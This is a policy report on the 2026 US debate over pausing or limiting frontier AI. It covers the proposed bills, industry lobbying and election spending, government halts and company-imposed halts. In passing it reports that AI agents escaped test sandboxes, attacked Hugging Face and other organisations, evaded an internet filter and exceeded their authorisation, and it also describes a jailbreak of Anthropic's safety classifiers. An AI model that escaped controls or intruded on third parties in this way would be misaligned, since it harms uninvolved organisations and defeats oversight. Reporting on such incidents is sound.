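Large American banks fought the 2023 capital proposal together, but AI companies disagree about how far the government should restrict them. By the end of November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for limits on their companies' most advanced work. Yet OpenAI's president and some of Silicon Valley's richest investors had paid for an election campaign against strict regulation. Congress had passed none of the main proposals, and only one of them would stop AI development across the industry.

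### What the proposals would stop

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) in September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek such a ban. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the bill would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that OpenAI's GPT-4 probably passed in 2023.

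During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or release any that were not already out. They could apparently keep selling their existing models, so they would lose less income than the drilling companies did in 2010. But unless the final text exempts safety work, they could not retrain a released model to fix a dangerous fault.

The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written the required safety rules. Companies could do nothing to meet that condition, just as California's utilities could not open a waste repository. Senators who opposed the department could prolong the pause by refusing to confirm its leaders, while a president who opposed the pause could shorten it by filling the posts quickly and approving weak rules.

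*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released before introducing the bill, proposes prison sentences of up to 20 years for people who recklessly break some of the bill's provisions. Others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. The summary also proposes a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. The threat of prison makes up for a weakness of fines, since managers cannot avoid a sentence by letting the company go bankrupt.

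Sanders had already proposed a different pause in March. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. Inspectors can easily find a building site, but companies could keep training models in their existing data centres.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down, limit access to, suspend or shut down a single dangerous AI system, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face.

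A company that ignored a shutdown order would owe up to $20 million a day. The bill generally covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. A company at that revenue minimum takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the fine would ruin it. But a company that takes in $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day, might prefer to pay the fine.

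The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) deals mainly with disclosure. Its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, was reworking it in November to require more reporting of safety incidents and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

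Politico reported in October that Anthropic had circulated its own draft bill. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or shut the model down only if it posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could bring a case, and only federal judges in Washington could order a halt, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*.

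These conditions would make it hard for the government to act early. With leaded petrol, the EPA had to show only a significant risk, but under Anthropic's draft, officials would have to show that a disaster was imminent. That might be impossible with a model that nobody outside the company had tested.

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something much broader. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists his five principles for a law covering frontier companies:

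- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
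- Regulators would block models that passed set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei did not say where the thresholds should be. If regulators set them low enough, the last principle could stop every leading company at once, so it comes closer to a mandated pause than anything in the October draft.

| Proposal | What it would stop | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|
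| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Training and new releases above the computing threshold | A new department with staff and rules; the ban on superintelligence is permanent |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | Construction of new data centres | A law protecting the public from AI |
| AI Kill Switch Act | One company's dangerous system | A decision by the government |
| FRONTIER Act, as reworked | Nothing; it requires reports and audits | – |
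| Anthropic's October draft | One model that poses an imminent threat | A decision by a court |
| Amodei's November principles | Use of a new model to build its successors; training or release of models that outpace safety | A 60–90 day wait; better safety measures |

### Keeping the states from acting

AI companies opposed milder rules well before anyone in Congress proposed a pause. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them over a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits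 probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

The next year, Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI regulation without replacing it with comparable federal rules. A budget bill would have barred state AI laws for ten years, but in July 2025 the Senate removed that clause by 99 votes to 1. Daniel Castro called the vote "a major setback for U.S. leadership in AI" in *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose donors include technology companies. A second attempt also failed that year, according to NOTUS, a political news site.

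In December 2025 President Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the states' rules stayed in force unless a judge struck them down. The Standard reported that a later order, Executive Order 14409, ruled out mandatory licensing of new models before release. In June 2026 the White House was negotiating with Senator Marsha Blackburn, offering to support laws on children's online safety in return for federal preemption, which would override state AI laws. ITIF (2026) supported preemption but warned that combining the issues could sabotage all of them.

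Companies can't easily build a different model for each state, which is a reasonable argument for a single national rule. But that argument supports replacing the state laws with an equally strong federal one, which the 2025 proposal did not provide. Trahan's revised bill would preempt only weaker state laws, and Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary and, like Responsible Care in its early years, has no penalties.

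Industry groups have opposed the proposed pauses mainly by citing lost benefits and competition from China. ITIF (2026) said that a ban on superintelligence would sacrifice medical and economic progress, that AI's benefits were already tangible, that many of the worst risks "remain speculative", and that China would continue development. The Texas Association of Business (2026) made much the same case against the data centre moratorium, asking Congress to address only "specific, demonstrable risks".

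The lost benefits could be large, as they were for patients who waited for useful medicines after 1962. The demand for demonstrable risks is weaker, because nobody can demonstrate what a superintelligent system would do before someone builds one. A legislature that waited for a demonstration could act only after the danger had arrived. The industry groups' forecasts of medical breakthroughs and lasting Chinese dominance also concern systems that don't exist yet.

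### Slower, but not stopped

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down. He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI was speeding up AI development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked companies that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones they had then, but that an extra year or two of safety research now could greatly reduce the danger.

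Anthropic's CEO called for an AI slowdown but opposed a pause. "Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", he wrote in September. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

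Amodei's argument about China depends on how far ahead the American companies are. He estimates that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A slowdown of a few months would shrink that lead without ending it, but a pause with no end date would eventually eliminate it. This is a good reason to prefer a slowdown if America acts alone. But the extra year or two that Amodei wants is longer than the lead, so his plan also requires China to cooperate or fall further behind.

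He hopes for some cooperation and also supports three bills to tighten controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. One would ban the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, and OpenAI backs all three, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. A temporary sales ban is also a mandated pause, but Nvidia and its Chinese customers would bear most of the cost. The ozone treaty's trade restrictions similarly put pressure on countries outside it, but any country could escape them by joining, an option the chip bans don't give China.

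Some prominent Chinese scientists have supported limits on AI, although opponents of a pause often treat China's refusal as certain. In October 2025, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed an international statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public supported it. However, neither their signatures nor an American law could bind the Chinese government.

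Amodei's waiting period would slow development only if automation had made it very fast. Suppose a company now takes six months to build each new model, and AI cuts that to one month. The company could then build 12 models a year instead of two. If it had to wait 90 days after each model before starting the next, it could build about three. The rule would prevent most of the acceleration, but the company would still build models faster than it does now. It could also keep working with its older models during the wait.

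Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety group, similarly told TechCrunch that the waiting periods were too short and that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Sanders has defended his own bill by saying that people racing towards a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argued that regulators cannot yet reliably tell which models are dangerous, so companies might carry on much as before with "a stamp of approval". If they are right, regulators could not safely enforce the capability thresholds either.

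Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with many of the principles but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them. He said the only federal bill the company had supported was the October draft, which would have preempted some state laws and made it hard to block dangerous models. Anthropic said the draft reflected policies it had promoted since June. Its published framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, does propose letting the government block dangerous releases, with limits on how officials could use that power. Bullock's criticism is strongest on preemption, because Amodei now says that states should be free to adopt stronger protections. But Anthropic had supported state transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, as Amodei pointed out in June.

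Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei's proposal would let companies that can afford large legal teams write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also said Amodei had no plan for controlling the officials who could switch AI off. The risk of regulatory capture is real, but Amodei would exempt smaller companies, so the rules would not apply to a newcomer until it reached the frontier.

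Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Google kept releasing models, with four in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, although a company can support a common limit and still compete until one exists. Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Its shares, which had started trading two weeks earlier, rose more than 10% that day. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to ruin the company, but the shares were also recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise is weak evidence of what a longer pause would cost.

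### Election spending in 2026

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterm elections. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light federal rules that override the states'. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that Brockman and his wife gave another $25 million. The other network, Public First, backs candidates who want stricter rules and has the support of Amodei and other safety advocates.

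Published totals for their spending differ because they count different things. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) added up what the two networks spent on primaries. Gage counted independent expenditures (money spent for or against federal candidates without coordinating with a campaign) by all AI-focused super PACs. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit gave broader totals for the two networks, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported what they had raised. The largest figure, from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), combines AI with cryptocurrency.

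| Total | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | The two networks' spending on primaries | Sledge |
| $72.3 million | Independent expenditures by AI super PACs, to 6 November | Gage |
| At least $117 million | The two networks: $63 million by Public First, $54 million by Leading the Future | NDTV Profit |
| About $205 million | Money raised: $125 million for Leading the Future, $80 million for Public First Action | Scripps News |
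| $250 million | Spending by AI and cryptocurrency groups | White |

The gap between $72 million and $117 million probably comes mostly from spending outside federal races. For example, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on the Florida governor's race. Public First's $63 million is also self-reported. White's total fits the lower count better than it first appears to, because the cryptocurrency group Fairshake accounts for $166 million of it. That leaves at most $84 million for AI groups and smaller cryptocurrency groups. None of these totals is final, since the groups' post-election reports were due on 3 December.

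By either count, supporters of stricter rules outspent their opponents. Gage estimates that supporters spent $44.4 million and opponents $27.9 million. Olson's theory predicts that a large public will struggle to match a small industry, but part of the industry supplied much of the money on the public's side. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First Action raised, according to Scripps News. Anthropic has stipulated that its donations cannot pay for election campaigns, Sledge reported, but donations that cover a group's other expenses can free up money for campaigns.

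The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost in June. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that such spending was partly a signal to other politicians that the industry would target anyone who pushed for regulation without consulting it.

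But the campaign against Bores also hurt Leading the Future. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Both networks then avoided most close races and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future could still report wins for 41 of its 48 congressional candidates, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First, but many of its candidates held safe seats. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

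The ads often avoided the subject of AI. Leading the Future planned to discuss issues such as immigration and economic opportunity, sometimes without mentioning AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). This made sense when two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll thought AI would do more harm than good. It also meant that winning gave candidates no mandate to oppose regulation. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future backed for governor of Florida, later supported state AI rules. The new House will include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and whom Public First supported.

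The Democrats won both houses of Congress, but opponents can block a pause without a majority. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, where the Democrats will have 56. Trump has called the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax", and if he vetoed the bill, supporters would need 67 senators and as many as 290 representatives. That is at least 11 more senators and up to 31 more representatives than the Democrats had won when Lau and colleagues counted. A pause would therefore need substantial Republican support, and not every Democrat wants one.

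### How far the tobacco comparison holds

Amodei and Altman warn in public that their product may become impossible to control, so "denial campaign" does not describe their statements as it does those of the tobacco companies, which publicly denied risks they accepted internally. Trump and some industry groups do dispute the worst AI risks, though they may sincerely doubt them. A regulator still cannot assume that AI developers disclose everything they know, but it can cite their public warnings, which nobody could do with cigarette makers in 1954.

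The industry can use several of the older methods without denying the risk. Preemption moves the decision to an authority more favorable to the industry. A rule that requires proof of an imminent catastrophe leaves the burden of proof on the public, much as Kehoe's rule did. The warning about foreign rivals is stronger here than in most earlier cases, because the proposed pause covers development as well as sales.

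Like Ethyl in 1925 and DuPont in the 1970s, some AI companies have also promised to restrain themselves while reserving the right to decide when the danger has become serious enough. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if they could not make it safe.

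Anthropic is more like DuPont in 1986 than like the tobacco companies, because DuPont accepted a worldwide limit on CFCs while refusing to stop making them. But DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, while Anthropic has no substitute to sell. It therefore has less to gain from a full pause than DuPont had from the phase-out, and more reason to prefer rules that slow its rivals as much as itself.

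Bullock has suggested a test of Anthropic's sincerity, in which somebody writes Amodei's principles into a strong federal bill and the company says publicly whether it supports the bill. Amodei has promised to make passing such a law one of his top priorities. Once a bill exists, Anthropic's lobbying disclosures and the amendments it asks for will be better evidence of its sincerity than Amodei's essays.

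## What has stopped AI companies so far, and could a mandated pause be enforced?

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two AI models by using export controls, which restrict what American companies may send abroad. Congress had passed no law for halting an AI model. Other halts that year came from informal government requests or from the companies themselves. The government's interventions affected only the release or use of particular models, whereas a mandated pause would have to stop companies from training new ones.

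### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave a less restricted version of the same model, Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations to use in defending computer systems. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that blocked requests likely to help with a cyberattack.

Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies also called the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On 12 June officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but failed. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. A Commerce Department letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10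 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

The letter barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for the company. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it cut off everyone's access to both because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic obeyed but objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that no company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only under a fair and transparent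 process set out in law.

The administration described a much more serious problem. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the report, thought the government had overreacted. The government disclosed no specific finding of its own, so outsiders heard mostly one side of the technical argument.

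The order's legal basis was uncertain. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. But Fable's users only send it questions and receive answers. They never receive the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and would let them run a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considered it a stretch to call this an export, and noted that the rule the department cited concerned military intelligence in a short list of countries, not all foreigners. Rozenshtein found the legal theory plausible, but noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests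 that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June.

The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to its most powerful models and to assign staff to help test them.

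The order clearly caused the withdrawal, rather than Anthropic's own judgment. Hours of requests had failed, but Anthropic ended access within five hours of the letter and restored the public model the day after the controls ended. Anthropic had good reasons not to fight for long. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted that a hostile government could have put the sale at risk. But the government had only stopped one company from offering two models, and for less than three weeks. Customers could use other models, and Anthropic could keep training new ones, although its foreign researchers had lost access to its best tools.

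### OpenAI's delayed release

OpenAI restricted a model release without being ordered to. In late June the administration asked it to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had not previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. According to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), OpenAI announced on 26 June that customers would need government clearance, and said this was not how it preferred to release models.

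The Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the model while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI then released the model to the public on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Fortune, 2026).

In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied that OpenAI had needed permission, saying that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies" and that any testing was voluntary. That was probably correct legally, since an executive order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licensing. But the government made its request less than two weeks after shutting down Anthropic's models for refusing a similar one, so OpenAI had good reason to expect the same treatment if it refused. One person familiar with the Anthropic case told Axios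 that the government now had a licensing system in practice.

An informal system like this can act quickly, but nobody can appeal a request. Rivals and the public also can't tell what a company had to change, or whether the government would ask the same of the next company.

### Halts that companies imposed on themselves

OpenAI's own halts followed failures by its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability found a way onto the internet, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents four days later, according to Perez, the law professor who wrote *The Law of Stop*.

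On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models, which it was preparing for release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models where they could operate software tools. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed government websites. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

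In a similar case, Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. In August the company said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that it also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system that automatically ends a task if a model seems to be trying to escape.

Anthropic's later halt did not follow an incident. By late October the company had decided to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a new model. On 30 November Amodei announced that pretraining would start in January instead of November, and called the delay a precaution. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, he said the company needed time to protect its model weights from theft and make its models behave more reliably, and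 that it might extend the delay. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models.

At the same time, Anthropic began an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security work can start at once. The wait is short even if AI speeds up research a great deal. A company that could build 12 models a year would still build about eight with a 14-day wait after each one.

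| Halt | What prompted it | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause, August | The attack on Hugging Face | The attack, which outside researchers investigated, but not the pause |
| OpenAI's wider pause, September | Agents evading controls | Little beyond OpenAI's own reports |
| OpenAI's shelved release | Internal test results | That customers did not get the model |
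| Anthropic's paused training environments | Break-ins during tests | Little beyond Anthropic's own reports |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Precaution | A statement to investors |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Precaution | Little so far |

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see the training start. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in its prospectus, filed on 26 October. Companies can be sued for false statements in a prospectus, so the delay was probably real. The filing is weaker evidence that the delay was costly, because outsiders cannot tell how ready Anthropic was to start in November.

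The incidents also make OpenAI's explanation for its pauses believable, because a company whose agents attack third parties has an interest in stopping to find out why. But its rivals can't count on a halt that OpenAI can end whenever it likes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a group that works on AI standards, told Fortune that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

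### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Perez tried to measure how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, using 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified each case using instructions he had written in advance. He used fixed rules to settle their disagreements, judged the hardest cases himself, and removed 187 in which AI played only an incidental part.

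Of the remaining 1,213 incidents, 972 (80%) involved no stop. Perez counted an intervention as a stop only if it interrupted the system while it was causing harm, so withdrawing a product after the damage was done did not count. Private decisions, such as withdrawing a product, were the most common of the 241 stops, with 76. Government agencies ordered 58 and courts ordered 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34 cases, and built-in technical controls stopped it in 32.

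Perez judged that a stop would have been possible in 632 of the incidents without one, but that something needed for it was missing. He classified the missing element as legal or institutional in 506 cases and technical in 126. For example, American courts kept using a program that predicted whether defendants would reoffend, despite evidence of racial bias, because nobody had clear responsibility for withdrawing it. Among AI agents, technical gaps outnumbered legal ones 30 to 5.

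The coding is least reliable on these finer questions. In 80% of cases, the two models agreed on what had stopped a system, but most cases had no stop, so chance agreement would have been high. Perez reports a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, which implies that two coders guessing at the same overall rates would have agreed about 63% of the time. On whether a stop had been feasible, the models agreed in only 60% of cases, with a kappa of 0.32. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, mostly difficult ones, and changed the coding of five.

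One coding rule also favoured his argument that law matters more than technology: he classified deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, although he accepted that no technology can reliably screen them out beforehand. The database leaves out harms that nobody reported, and people are less likely to report a danger that someone stopped in time. The 80% figure therefore covers only reported harms, most of which involved false or abusive content, and is weak evidence of how often a government could halt a training run.

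Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies and found that only seven contained a binding requirement to stop or to be able to stop. Those seven came from the European Union, California, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Among other things, they let authorities suspend a service or require a system to have a stop control. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI promised in their safety policies to delay or withhold models, but nobody could enforce those promises as law.

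### Europe, data centres and antitrust

The European Union has the broadest of these powers over frontier models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order affects sales in Europe but does not stop a company from training its next model in California.

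A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of annual turnover is about eleven days' revenue. If ignoring an order kept a product on sale for six months, a single fine of that size would be small compared with the revenue.

But a fine of eleven days' revenue would take nearly four months' profit from a company that keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit. The fine is also based on worldwide revenue, while the order affects only European sales. For a company that earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe, 3% of the total equals about 55 days of European revenue. And the company would still be defying an order in a market where it has offices, customers and contracts. The eleven-day comparison therefore shows that a fine might not deter a very profitable violation, not that companies would ignore the Commission.

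The Commission also has to learn about a danger before it can act. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the scope of this duty is unclear. It says OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

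American local governments have more direct control over data centres, because developers need land, water and electricity. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large project called Project Blue. Its developers then pursued a version outside the city's limits that would use less water. A state can stop developers from avoiding restrictions by moving outside a city. In July 2025 Ohio's utilities commission ordered large new data centres in one utility's service area to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they reserve, even if they use less. Requests for power there later fell by more than half, partly because speculative projects dropped out.

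A national restriction can still push construction abroad. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of their demand for land and power, and began accepting a few under stricter conditions in 2022. Many developers built across the border in Malaysia. Such limits, like the moratorium Sanders proposed, also leave companies free to train models in existing data centres.

AI companies could agree to stop together, but American antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint decision to hold back products looks much like an agreement to limit output. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The court held that competitors could not justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. The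 Justice Department had also sued the carmakers in 1969 over an alleged agreement to hold back a technology.

Companies face much less antitrust risk if they publish safety methods or jointly ask Congress for a law than if they agree on a date to stop work. A binding pause would largely remove the risk, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its rivals. Companies that want to slow down but fear competition therefore have a practical reason to ask for one.

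### Could inspectors find a forbidden training run?

The largest training runs are fairly easy to locate because they need enormous data centres with their own power connections, but smaller runs are not. A rule that started at 10²⁵ computing operations, the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill, would cover runs small enough to fit in an ordinary server building. Nvidia's H100 chip, which went on sale in 2022, can reasonably be assumed to perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 289,000 chip-days (10²⁵ divided by 4 × 10¹⁴, then by the 86,400 seconds in a day), which is 29 days with 10,000 chips or less than ten months with 1,000.

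In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to inspect AI chips. Each chip would occasionally record a trace of the model it was training. Inspectors would examine a random sample, and the company would have to show that permitted training had produced each trace.

Such a sample could be small. If a company owns a million chips and uses 10,000 of them (1%) for a forbidden run, each randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of not having been used in it. The chance that a sample of 300 chips would include none of those used is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This assumes that the chips' records are accurate and that inspectors know about every chip, since a company could avoid the sample entirely by using chips it had never declared.

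Governments would therefore have to track who owns the chips. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines needed to print the most advanced ones. Governments could enforce a pause through these suppliers, much as the EPA reduced lead in petrol through a few hundred refineries. But chips last for years, unlike a tank of petrol, so cutting off new supplies would not affect the chips that companies already have.

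Inspectors would also have to tell permitted work from forbidden work. AI companies use the same chips to serve customers, study safety and build stronger models. A company could describe a training run as safety research, much as a bank can describe a speculative trade as a hedge. A limit on a company's total computing power, like the cap on Wells Fargo's assets, would be harder to evade, but it would also restrict services for customers.

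A fixed threshold would weaken over time too. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, estimated that better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance roughly every eight months. At that rate, two years later a company could match a model at the threshold with an eighth of the computing power. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would bring many more data centres under inspection.

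If a pause also required companies to delete models, inspectors would have even less evidence of compliance. Perez describes two cases in which the US Federal Trade Commission made companies delete facial-recognition models. The agency relied on sworn statements that they had done so, because anyone can copy a model's weights quickly and an outsider cannot easily prove that no copy remains.

### Permission to train and permission to resume

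A government could make violations easier to detect by requiring a licence before training. A cloud provider would then have to see the licence before renting out thousands of chips, just as a customs officer can ask for a certificate. This would work less well with companies that own their data centres, as several of the largest developers do. There, the government would need inspectors on site or employees willing to report violations.

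Losing permission would also harm a developer more than an occasional fine. In June, Anthropic had to stop sales while it disputed the evidence. A training licence would put a developer in the same position earlier, before it had a model to sell or use. Congress would have to create the power to require one, because export law applies only when something reaches a foreigner, and an American company can train a model without exporting it.

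The harder problem is deciding when to let companies resume. Anthropic's models returned quickly because the government was worried about one jailbreak and the company could train a classifier to block it. American regulators could specify repairs before letting the Boeing 737 MAX fly again because investigators knew what had gone wrong. A pause in frontier AI would aim to prevent loss of control over systems that companies have not yet built, and researchers have no agreed test for that risk. If the law required only a safety report, companies could resume as soon as someone wrote one, but if it required proof of safety, the pause might last as long as California's restriction on nuclear plants.

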